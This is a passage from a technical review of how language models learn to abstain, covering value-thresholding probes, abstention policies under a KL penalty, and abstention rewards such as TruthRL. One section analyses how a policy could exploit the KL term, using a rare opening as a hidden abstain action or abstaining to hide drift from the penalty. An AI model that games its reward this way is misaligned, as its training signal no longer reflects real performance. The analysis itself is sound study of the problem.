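A later failure can be used to label early tokens because the labels average out. If a prefix leads to a correct answer with probability p, the expected loss is −p log V̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − V̂), which is lowest at V̂ = p. Just before the fork in the coin problem, 70% of the labels are 1. An estimate of 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an estimate of 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9.

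Davidov and colleagues prove that this training recovers V exactly if some setting of the probe's weights can represent V at every prefix. This is a strong assumption because the hidden state may not keep all the relevant information in the prefix. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) state that a similar probe's training target equals V only if the hidden states retain all the information in the prefix about the final result. If the hidden state were the same after "at least" and "exactly", the best possible estimate would be 0.70 in both cases, instead of 0.85 and 0.10.

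The proof also ignores the limits of real training data. A long prefix usually appears only once, so the probe has to generalise from similar hidden states. The 400 positions in one answer also share a single label, so they provide much less evidence than 400 separate answers. Davidov and colleagues put the probe's size at roughly 10,000 parameters. Since each hidden state has more than 3,000 numbers, this leaves room for only about three units in the middle layer, so the probe can represent only fairly simple functions. It adds almost nothing to the cost of each token, although their appendix gives a training time of 10 to 40 hours. (The appendix also lists models that don't appear in the main results, so that figure may come from other runs.)

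Once trained, the probe computes V̂ before every token. If V̂ is below the threshold, the program returns ⊥; otherwise, the unchanged model writes the next token. The first check comes before the model has written anything, so the program can also abstain based on the prompt alone.

In most of their tests, Davidov and colleagues chose a target abstention rate rather than a value for the fallback. They took the lowest estimate from each held-out answer and set the threshold so that the target share of these minimums fell below it. When they set the threshold on half of the test data and applied it to the other half, the abstention rate missed its target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

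### Results on mathematics problems

The main experiments use two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters. Davidov and colleagues tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Without abstaining, Qwen answered 88% of the GSM8K problems correctly and Phi-3 answered 87%.

The experiments compared value-thresholding with three methods that decide only once whether to abstain. One is a probe trained for a single position. Another asks the model whether it can answer the question correctly and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The third fine-tunes the model to output an "abstain" or "do not abstain" token. Each of these decided either at the prompt or after a fixed number of tokens (20 on GSM8K and 100 on OlympiadBench).

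The largest differences came on OlympiadBench at an abstention rate of 90%:

| Method | Selective accuracy, Phi-3 | Selective accuracy, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Best method at the prompt | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Best method at token 100 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Value-thresholding | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 with value-thresholding answers 10 and gets 6.4 right on average, compared with 3.4 for the best alternative. It would have solved 16 without abstaining, so abstaining also loses 9.6 correct answers. In a summary for general readers, Davidov and colleagues write that the method nearly doubles accuracy on the hardest problems. That is true of Phi-3 at this abstention rate, but Qwen's accuracy is only about a fifth higher than with the best alternative. The differences in average reward, J, are smaller still, because the model answers only one problem in ten.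 At equal abstention rates, the difference in J is the difference in selective accuracy multiplied by (1 − α), which gives 0.03 for Phi-3 and 0.016 for Qwen.

Value-thresholding had the highest selective accuracy at every abstention rate, for both models and both sets of problems. On GSM8K it reached 0.92 at 10% abstention and 0.99 at 90%.

Davidov and colleagues report that value-thresholding saved 63–86% as many tokens as a probe at the prompt when both abstained on 10% of problems, and 92–95% as many when both abstained on 90%. If the abandoned answers would have been of average length, abstaining at the prompt on 10% of problems saves 10% of all tokens, and value-thresholding saves 6.3–8.6%. This reduction in savings is modest given value-thresholding's higher accuracy.

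Davidov and colleagues average over five random seeds, but each seed retrains the probe on the same split of the questions, so the error bars don't show how much the results would change with different questions. If a test set had 1,000 questions, 90% abstention would leave 100 answers, and a selective accuracy of 0.64 would have a margin of about ±0.09. Phi-3's lead of 0.30 would be well outside that margin, but Qwen's lead of 0.16 is less secure.

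### Where the improvement comes from

The early stops on GSM8K are puzzling. At abstention rates of 60–80%, the median stop came after only 9 to 14 tokens. At 70% abstention, value-thresholding reached a selective accuracy of 0.975 for Phi-3 and 0.990 for Qwen, while the best method at token 20 reached just 0.871 and 0.885, hardly better than never abstaining. If a probe trained specifically for token 20 finds so little information there, the hidden states at token 10 are unlikely to contain much more.

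A plausible explanation is that many of the early stops are close to random, and a smaller number of later stops removes most of the errors. The Qwen results are consistent with this. Of every 100 answers, 88 would have been correct, and value-thresholding keeps 30, nearly all of them correct. About 58 of the 70 abandoned answers would also have been correct. Checking the finished answer might achieve the same selective accuracy, but Davidov and colleagues did not test this because they aimed to save computation, so we can't tell from their results how much of the accuracy gain depends on stopping early.

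Other probing studies also suggest that the middle of an answer adds little information. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would be correct. Half of the answers in each data set were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model and problems | Before the first token | Halfway | 90% complete | Complete |
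|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 60.0% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 71.4% |

Halfway through an answer, the probes were at most 2.4 percentage points more accurate than before the first token. However, the design favours predictions made from the prompt alone, because Afzal and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token. The prompt therefore fully determined each answer, which isn't true when a model samples its tokens at random.

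The signal was also strongest near the end in Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, which covers models trained to reason at length. Such a model often tries several approaches to a problem, each leading to an intermediate answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the MATH competition problems, a probe predicted whether the next intermediate answer would be correct with a peak accuracy of 79%. Accuracy was 14 points lower a tenth of the way towards that answer, 10 points lower halfway, and still 5 points lower at 95%. (About 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting success would score nearly as high as the peak.)

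Length may explain another part of the advantage. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so a rule that checks every token has more chances to stop them. Suppose correct answers take 300 tokens and wrong ones 400, and a rule abandons answers at random with a probability of 0.6% per token. It would abandon about 90% of answers and raise Phi-3's selective accuracy on OlympiadBench from 16% to about 26%, without using any information about the answers. This effect is far too small to explain the reported 64%, but methods that check only once don't benefit from it. A comparison with a rule based on length alone would measure the effect.

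### Transfer, noise and calibration

Davidov and colleagues found that a probe trained on GSM8K did nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. The loss was slightly larger for a probe trained on OlympiadBench and tested on GSM8K, but both transferred probes still beat the methods that decide only once whether to abstain.

Both sets contain mathematics problems, though, and Zhang and colleagues found that probes transfer less well to problems that are less like their training data. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH, 0.69 on the harder AIME competition problems, and 0.56 on logic puzzles. On AIME, its predicted probabilities also differed from the actual success rates by 25 percentage points on average,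 compared with 5 points on GSM8K.

To test how errors in V̂ affect the rule, Davidov and colleagues added random noise to the estimates. On GSM8K, selective accuracy fell by 1–2% when the noise was as large as the standard deviation of the answers' lowest estimates, and by 7–9% when it was twice as large. The larger loss is more than half of the maximum 12 or 13 points that abstention could add on these problems. Results on OlympiadBench were more sensitive to noise, but abstaining still helped at every level they tried.

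The estimates are also miscalibrated, so Davidov and colleagues corrected for this when estimating the reward J. They used isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. For each threshold, they fitted a function that maps the estimates at the moment of stopping to how often the abandoned answers would have been correct. They then used the corrected threshold as r_⊥. Value-thresholding earned more reward than always abstaining, never abstaining, or any of the alternatives. This adds little to the accuracy results, because at the same abstention rate and r_⊥, the method with the higher selective accuracy always earns more. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that calibration needs to improve for developers who set the threshold directly to the fallback's value.

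### Toxic text

The same rule can avoid toxic text if V is the chance that the finished text will be non-toxic. Davidov and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, with 500 sentence openings for training and 500 for testing, and used the language model Claude to label each completed sentence as toxic or not. At an abstention rate of 30%, none of the remaining sentences were toxic. The best method that decides at the prompt needed a rate of 60% to achieve this.

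With about 350 sentences left, the true toxic rate could still be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence. The labels also come from a single model. The experiment doesn't include the natural baseline, a filter that checks each finished sentence. Such a filter would waste little computation because the texts are only one sentence long.

### Long answers and false stops

Recent reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, far more than the models in these experiments. Value-thresholding stops at the first estimate below the threshold, so the lowest estimate determines whether the model stops at all, and the lowest of many noisy estimates is too low on average. Suppose V stays at 0.7 throughout an answer and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 300 estimates will be about 0.41 on average, and the lowest of 10,000 about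 0.31. With a threshold of 0.4, the model would usually abandon the longer answer despite its 70% chance of success.

Errors at neighbouring tokens are probably similar, which makes the effect smaller than in this example. A developer can also lower the threshold until the overall abstention rate is right, but with a single threshold the model will still abandon long answers more often than short ones. The noise test can't measure how fast false stops accumulate, because it compares results at the same abstention rate and uses short answers.

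The closest test on long reasoning gives reason for caution. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters working on hard mathematics problems, using labels for whether the final answer was right. The probe made one estimate for each step of at least 400 tokens, using the hidden states from that step and all earlier ones. At the final step, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as their standard.

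They also sampled continuations from points along each wrong answer to find when it became unrecoverable, meaning that its estimated chance of success was at most 10% from that point on. For 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers that became unrecoverable partway through, the probe still gave a success probability of at least 0.5 at the final step. Value-thresholding is meant to stop exactly these answers. The probe did about as badly on wrong answers that were unrecoverable from the start, which were the most common kind.

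The probe was well calibrated on average because most answers were correct, so its overconfidence on the wrong ones had little effect. An estimate V̂ that is well calibrated on average can still be far from V on the answers that need stopping. Subhnil and colleagues did not run a stopping rule. Some of the missed answers may have had a low estimate at an earlier step, so value-thresholding might catch more than 19% of them. But the answers that became unrecoverable tended to do so late, when less computation was left to save.

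The hidden states may contain more information than this probe extracted. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the success rates of the sampled continuations. Unlike the first probe, it tended to give lower scores to answers that had become unrecoverable than to wrong answers that could still recover. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the better labels may not fully explain this difference. Training on such labels also takes much more computation, because each label requires 8 or 16 continuations.

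Zhang and colleagues report more encouraging results for long reasoning. Their probe worked much better on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B than a similar probe did on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model without training in long reasoning. When the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer was high, they stopped the reasoning and returned that answer. On MATH, this saved 24% of the tokens, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full reasoning. The system checked only at intermediate answers, about seven times per problem, so it had few chances to stop by mistake. It never abstained, so the saving came from answers that were already good enough. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) similarly trains probes to detect when the model's answer will no longer change, which makes further reasoning unnecessary. A settled answer may still be wrong, so this signal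 alone isn't enough to decide when to abstain.

Checking only once prevents false stops from accumulating. In an early example, *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict partway through a response whether it would do better by starting again. The model began 16 responses to each prompt, and after 128 tokens the system dropped the 12 with the worst predictions. This cut the average number of tokens per prompt from 7,259 to 3,220, while the model's win rate against GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%. The task is easier than abstention because the system only has to rank responses to the same prompt, and dropping a good one does little harm if another good one remains.

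## How does a KL penalty change the best abstention policy?

The stopping experiments left the language model's weights unchanged, so they involved no KL penalty. When the objective includes this penalty, as it usually does in reinforcement learning, the highest-scoring policy differs from Chow's rule, though training may not find that policy.

Suppose a model decides at the prompt whether to answer. The reference policy abstains with probability p₀, and when it answers, it is correct with probability q. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the KL penalty applies to both abstentions and answers.

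### The abstention probability in closed form

For any reward r and any β above zero, the best policy reweights the reference policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x, y)/β} / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

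Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. Any other policy therefore scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π*, a loss that *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also derives. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

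With an abstain action there are three kinds of outcome. Before division by Z, abstaining has weight p₀ · e^{r_⊥/β}, correct answers have (1 − p₀) · q · e^{1/β}, and wrong answers have (1 − p₀)(1 − q). Dividing the weight for abstaining by the sum of the other two and taking the logarithm gives

log-odds of abstaining = log( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) + (r_⊥ − V_soft)/β,

V_soft = β log( 1 − q + q · e^{1/β} ).

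The soft value, V_soft, is the most reward the model can expect from answering after subtracting the KL penalty for changing its answers. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the same expression inside the logarithm for right-or-wrong rewards without an abstain action.

The KL penalty replaces the hard threshold with a gradual one. The abstention probability is higher than the reference policy's rate, p₀, when r_⊥ is above V_soft, and lower when r_⊥ is below it. The table shows a prompt with q = 0.3, r_⊥ = 0.4 and p₀ = 0.1.

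| β | Soft value | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 0.100 | 0.270 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.102 | 0.372 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.099 | 0.485 | 0.416 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.078 | 0.701 | 0.221 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.0009 | 0.9990 | 0.0001 |

Chow's rule would have the model abstain on this prompt every time, because 0.3 is below 0.4. As the KL penalty weakens, however, the regularised policy almost stops abstaining.

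### Why a weak penalty removes the need to abstain

A weak penalty lets the policy change its answers as well as its abstention rate. The model can drop all wrong answers and make each correct one 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely. The divergence is then log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At β = 0.1, this change incurs a penalty of 0.12, which leaves 0.88 of the reward for a correct answer, while abstaining would earn at most 0.4.

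For any q above zero, however small, V_soft is at least 1 − β log(1/q), so it approaches 1 as β approaches zero, and the abstention probability approaches zero for every r_⊥ below 1. If q is exactly zero, V_soft is also zero and the model ends up always abstaining. As β grows, V_soft approaches q, but the penalty becomes so strong that the policy stays at the reference. The formula therefore reduces to Chow's comparison of r_⊥ with q only when β is so large that the comparison has almost no effect on the policy.

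The success probability at which the best policy neither raises nor lowers its abstention rate is

q = (e^{r_⊥/β} − 1) / (e^{1/β} − 1).

With r_⊥ = 0.4, this is 0.29 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 0.5, and 0.002 at β = 0.1.

Like the optimality theorem for value-thresholding, this optimum allows policies that the model could never learn. For example, a blind guess at a birthday is right once in 365 attempts, so at β = 0.1, V_soft is about 0.41, slightly above r_⊥. The best policy therefore abstains on 9% of attempts instead of the reference policy's 10%, and when it answers, it gives the right date 98% of the time.

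Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct, which keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers and drops the rest. A real network may be unable to represent that policy, in which case a much narrower one can score higher under a weak penalty. In Dymetman's toy example, three of the five possible outputs are correct, and the reference policy is correct half the time. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three correct outputs in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, and it scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. A model with such a narrow policy gives nearly the same answer every time, so the variation among its samples is a poor measure of how sure it is.

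Whether abstention disappears also depends on whether each answer is rewarded separately. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* studies a reward for getting at least one correct answer among k samples. The best policy then behaves as if β were replaced by β/(k(1 − p*)^{k−1}), where p* is its success probability, so the penalty has more influence as the policy improves. With q = 0.3, β = 0.1 and k = 4, the best policy is correct only about 66% of the time. An abstain action could still replace wrong answers, but a developer would first have to decide what reward an abstention earns within a group of samples.

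### The same formula at every token

*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) gives the general theory behind these results. An ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state to the highest average reward that any choice of action probabilities can give. The regularised version subtracts a penalty Ω from that average before maximising. If Ω is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, each state has exactly one best set of action probabilities, and together these form the unique optimal policy.

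When the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, the value of a prefix becomes

W(prefix) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | prefix) · e^{W(prefix + a)/β},

where a runs over all possible next tokens and W for a finished answer is its reward. The best policy chooses each token in proportion to its term in the sum. Geist and colleagues use a discount factor below 1 to guarantee a solution. Text generation needs no discount, because answers have a maximum length and backward induction from the end gives the same result.

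In the coin problem at β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.98 after "at least" and 0.77 after "exactly". The best policy writes "exactly" only 2.9% of the time, instead of 20%, and nearly always recovers when it does. A fallback worth 0.4 therefore adds little at either prefix. Value-thresholding, by contrast, works with a model that still writes "exactly" 20% of the time, and can only choose what to do after that mistake.

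### When only the gate can change

Suppose training can change how often the model answers but not what it answers. The reward for answering is then q, and there is no penalty on the answers themselves. The best policy maximises

a · r_⊥ + (1 − a) · q − β · KL_gate,

where a is the abstention probability and KL_gate compares it with p₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives the earlier formula with q in place of V_soft:

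log-odds of abstaining = log( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) + (r_⊥ − q)/β.

The same prompt now leads to the opposite result.

| β | Abstention probability, everything free to change | Abstention probability, only the gate free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.232 |
| 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.451 |
| 0.01 | below 10⁻²⁶ | 0.9996 |

With fixed answers, the best policy approaches Chow's rule as the penalty weakens. While the penalty remains, the decision also depends on how likely the reference policy is to abstain. The model abstains more than half the time when the success probability q is below r_⊥ + β log(p₀/(1 − p₀)), which is 0.29 at β = 0.05 and 0.38 at β = 0.01. As q rises, the abstention probability falls gradually, going from 90% to 10% over a range about 4.4β wide, or 0.22 at β = 0.05.

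A model that hardly ever abstains before training needs a much weaker penalty to learn to abstain. If p₀ is one in a million, β has to be below 0.007 before the model abstains on half its attempts at this prompt, compared with 0.046 if p₀ is one in ten. If p₀ is zero, no positive β is small enough.

Che and colleagues state this optimum as their Proposition 1, using the log-odds of answering, v:

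v* = v₀ + m(q)/β, where m(q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Here v₀ is the reference policy's log-odds of answering, and m(q) is the average score for answering on the penalty scale. At λ = 4.5 the Chow threshold is 0.82. In the coin problem q is 0.70, so m is −0.65. If the reference policy answers 88% of the time, as it does in simulations by Che and colleagues, v₀ is about 2. At β = 0.5 the best gate still answers 67% of the time. At β = 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, it answers about twice in 100,000 attempts.

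Near the threshold, the model's more likely choice can still be the worse one. With these numbers and β = 0.05, a model would usually answer prompts with q between 0.80 and 0.82, although abstaining would score higher. Che and colleagues prove that the width of this band is proportional to β. At β = 0.001, their simulation matched Chow's rule at every success probability they checked, and the model answered 25.9% of prompts, the same share as under the rule.

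Proposition 1 assumes that training can set the log-odds for each prompt independently. A language model computes them all from shared weights, and the gradient for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering it, so training may not reach this optimum.

Geist and colleagues bound the reward lost to regularisation by the range of the penalty. For a single decision with p₀ = 0.1, KL_gate lies between 0 and log 10, or 2.30, so the best regularised gate earns at most 2.30β less than Chow's rule. At β = 0.05 the bound is 0.115. The gate in the table abstains 45% of the time and earns 0.345 on average, 0.055 less than the 0.4 it would earn by always abstaining.

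### How much training can improve the answers

Most training falls somewhere between these two cases, since it can improve some answers but can't make every answer correct. Che and colleagues derive an identity that covers the whole range. On the scale from 0 to 1, it gives

log-odds of abstaining = log( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) + (r_⊥ − A)/β + K_ans − K_abs,

where A is the accuracy of the trained model's answers, and K_ans and K_abs are, as before, the divergences of its answers and refusals. With unchanged answers, A is q and both divergences are zero. If the model can choose any distribution over answers, the best value of A − βK_ans is V_soft.

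Suppose training can raise accuracy on the example prompt from 0.3 to at most 0.5. Reaching 0.5 requires a divergence of at least 0.087 nats, so at β = 0.1 answering is worth about 0.49 and the model abstains 4% of the time. If accuracy can't rise above 0.35, answering is always worth less than 0.4, and at β = 0.01 the model abstains 94% of the time. As β approaches zero, the best policy follows Chow's rule, but with the highest success probability that training can reach on that prompt, which may be well above the reference policy's q.

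Which formula fits better probably depends on the task. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, a right-or-wrong reward raised the share of correct answers by less than three percentage points. A model can't learn a fact it never had by sampling its own answers, so the gate-only formula fits better there. But when a model misreads a word in a mathematics problem that it solves on most attempts, training can make the correct attempts more common.

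A network that has memorised the correct answers to its training prompts may come close to V_soft on those prompts, so abstaining on them has little benefit. Its accuracy on new prompts may not have improved. To find the best abstention rate, a developer should therefore estimate A on questions outside the training set.

### When the reference policy moves

These formulas assume that the reference policy stays fixed. Geist and colleagues also analyse methods that penalise divergence from the previous iteration's policy, which change the log-odds of abstaining at every iteration. For a gate with q = 0.3, r_⊥ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each iteration adds (0.4 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.2 to the log-odds. After 50 iterations, the abstention probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.9996, the same as with a fixed reference policy and β = 0.01.

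In general, K complete rounds at strength β lead to the same policy as one round at β/K. Geist and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the average loss relative to the unregularised optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The penalty slows each step, but it no longer determines where the policy ends up. A developer who replaces the reference policy with a newer checkpoint several times during training therefore applies a weaker effective penalty than the stated β. In the first table, five rounds at β = 0.5 nearly eliminate abstention if the answers can also improve.

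### When abstaining carries no KL penalty

Davidov and colleagues leave ⊥ out of the KL calculation and apply the penalty only to finished answers. The Bellman condition keeps its form, so the policy should abstain when r_⊥ is above C, the expected reward for continuing, which now includes the penalty. C doesn't depend on the probability of abstaining at that position, because the stripped policy excludes ⊥. The threshold therefore stays hard for any β, and the reference policy's abstention rate doesn't affect the decision.

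The penalty still affects the decision because it lowers the value of answering. Without later abstentions, C is the chance of a correct answer minus β times the average drift, where drift is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained policy is than the reference policy to write that answer. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct and an average drift of 3 nats, so that the trained policy is typically about twenty times as likely to write it. At β = 0.1, finishing is worth

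0.6 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

With r_⊥ = 0.4, the model should abstain, even though it is right more often than not and would answer under Chow's rule. By abstaining, the policy avoids the penalty for moving away from the reference.

This effect is stronger because the penalty applies only at the end token. Suppose 2 of the 3 nats come from tokens the model has already written. Abandoning the answer avoids the 0.2 penalty for those tokens as well as the penalty for the rest. If the penalty applied token by token, the model would already have incurred the 0.2 whatever it did next. Finishing would then be worth 0.6 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, and the model should continue.

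Drift can also be negative for a particular answer, when the trained policy is less likely than the reference policy to write the text so far. Finishing the answer then earns a bonus instead of a penalty. At β = 0.1, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct and a drift of −1.5 nats is worth 0.45, so the model should finish it even though the fallback is worth more than 0.3.

A policy can exploit that bonus, as in the earlier example of two openings that the reference policy chooses with equal probability. Suppose finished answers are worth 0.4 on average after either opening, and r_⊥ is also 0.4. Without the KL term, every policy would average 0.4. But at β = 0.1, a policy that chooses the first opening 90% of the time, always abstains after it, and always finishes its answer after the second scores about 0.416, because each of its rare finished answers earns a bonus of 0.16. The first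 opening then works as an abstain action that the model can use at random, despite the hard threshold.

With a large vocabulary, the best policy can use an opening that the reference policy almost never writes, so that it gives up hardly any useful answers. If V_soft is below r_⊥ + β, it finishes with probability close to

e^{(V_soft − r_⊥)/β − 1}

and otherwise writes the useless opening and abstains. For q = 0.3, r_⊥ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, this policy finishes 48% of the time and scores 0.64. Never abstaining would score 0.54, and abstaining at once 0.40. The advantage over the better of those two is never more than about 0.37β. At β = 0.05 that is less than 0.02, so the flaw matters mainly when the penalty is strong.

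None of this affected the experiments of Davidov and colleagues, which used frozen models. If the frozen model is also the reference policy, every answer has zero drift and β has no effect. If reinforcement learning has moved the model away from an earlier reference policy, a rule that uses the penalised value would abandon some answers because they are unusual. Davidov and colleagues avoid this by setting β to zero for decisions at deployment. A developer who wants the penalised value has to train the probe differently, because the target is no longer a probability and can be negative. Davidov and colleagues prove that minimising the squared error recovers the penalised value in that case.

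### When abstaining carries its own penalty

Including the abstain action in the KL calculation only partly stops the model from avoiding the penalty for drift. The model is now penalised for changing how often it abstains, but Che and colleagues note that abstaining still hides changes in its answers from the KL penalty.

In the formula for the log-odds of abstaining, K_ans is not multiplied by β, so its effect doesn't depend on the strength of the penalty. A drift of 3 nats multiplies the odds of abstaining by e³, or about 20, at any β above zero. With an accuracy of 0.6, r_⊥ = 0.4, p₀ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the best gate abstains 1.5% of the time with no drift in the answers and 23% with a drift of 3 nats.

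A model that can choose its answers freely doesn't need to drift that far to gain so little accuracy. Raising accuracy from 0.3 to 0.6 takes only 0.19 nats when the policy changes only the balance between correct and wrong answers. Larger drift must have another source, such as a change of style learned from other prompts or an earlier stage of training. In a simulation by Che and colleagues in which training could also improve the answers, K_ans reached only 0.0016 nats by the end of the period they analysed, which would change the odds of abstaining by less than 0.2%. They expect a larger effect when something outside the abstention objective changes the answers.

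Long answers incur a larger KL penalty because drift from the reference model adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 300-token answer accumulates 3 nats and a 1,000-token answer accumulates 10. At β = 0.1, the penalty on the longer answer is 1.0, which cancels the whole reward for being correct. A one-symbol refusal has fixed wording, so its wording incurs no penalty. The best gate would therefore abstain on problems that need long solutions, even if the model nearly always solved them.

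## Which rewards have been used to train models to abstain?

Wei and colleagues trained models with TruthRL using a KL penalty weight, β, of 0.001. With a penalty this weak, the best gate is very close to Chow's rule, so the abstention reward should determine how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model gives it. Training runs with different rewards can show whether models learn to do this.

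### The first three-valued reward

The idea of giving abstentions their own reward is older than today's language models. In *Learning When Not to Answer*, Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) trained an agent that searches a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts. Asked for the capital of France, the agent starts at "France" and follows up to three links, for example to the president and then to the city where he lives. Earlier agents for this task earned 1 for reaching the right answer and 0 otherwise, so they always gave an answer. But some questions have no answer within reach, including 15.6% of those in a data set from Amazon's Alexa.

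Godin and colleagues added a "no answer" action. The agent chose it every time when it earned the same reward as a correct answer, so they settled on 10 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong one. On FB15k-237, a public data set, an agent without the new action answered 24.8% of questions correctly. With it, the agent declined 41.5% of questions and answered 23.5% correctly, so its selective accuracy (its accuracy on the questions it attempted) rose to 40.1%.

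Under Chow's rule, answering gives a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever q is above 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. The agent was more cautious. Abstaining on 41.5% of questions lowered its share of correct answers by 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that it would have got about 3% of those questions right. Its average reward works out at 2.31, compared with 2.40 for the agent that always answered. When Godin and colleagues lowered the reward for a correct answer to 0.625, the agent answered almost no questions, although answering all of them would still have earned a positive average reward. They had tuned the original rewards for a score that combines selective accuracy with coverage, so the values don't measure how bad a mistake is.

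### TruthRL

TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so its Chow threshold is 0.5. Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG questions, with and without retrieved web pages, and used a larger language model to grade the responses. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model and setting | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL reward |
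|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 30.6 / 48.1 / 21.3 | 35.3 / 64.5 / 0.2 | 24.9 / 8.7 / 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 49.0 / 38.4 / 12.6 | 53.7 / 45.3 / 1.0 | 50.4 / 17.3 / 32.3 |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half in every setting. The models also answered more questions correctly than before training when given documents, but fewer without them. In all four settings, the right-or-wrong reward produced more correct answers than TruthRL.

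The trained models abstained more often on harder questions. On GSM8K, Llama solved 83.0% of the problems before TruthRL training. After training, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5%. The results also depended on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model grader with a rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and answered none correctly.

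They also trained Llama, with documents, using abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which correspond to Chow thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 added 8.6 points of abstentions and removed 1.1 points of correct answers, so about 13% of the withdrawn answers had been correct. Under Chow's rule, this share should be between 25% and 50%, so the model with the lowest threshold still gave many answers that it should have withheld. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 added 9.7 points of abstentions and removed 6.1 points of correct answers, so about 63% of the withdrawn answers had been correct, which is within the expected range of 50% to 75%.

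Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best. However, they compare the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is also what a reward of 0 trains for. If an abstention is worth half as much as a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2. The best training reward therefore depends on what an abstention is worth to the user.

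### A sweep of fixed rewards

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the abstention reward more widely, keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used GRPO to train two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and added "I don't know" to the options.

| Abstention reward | Chow threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstains | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstains |
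|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
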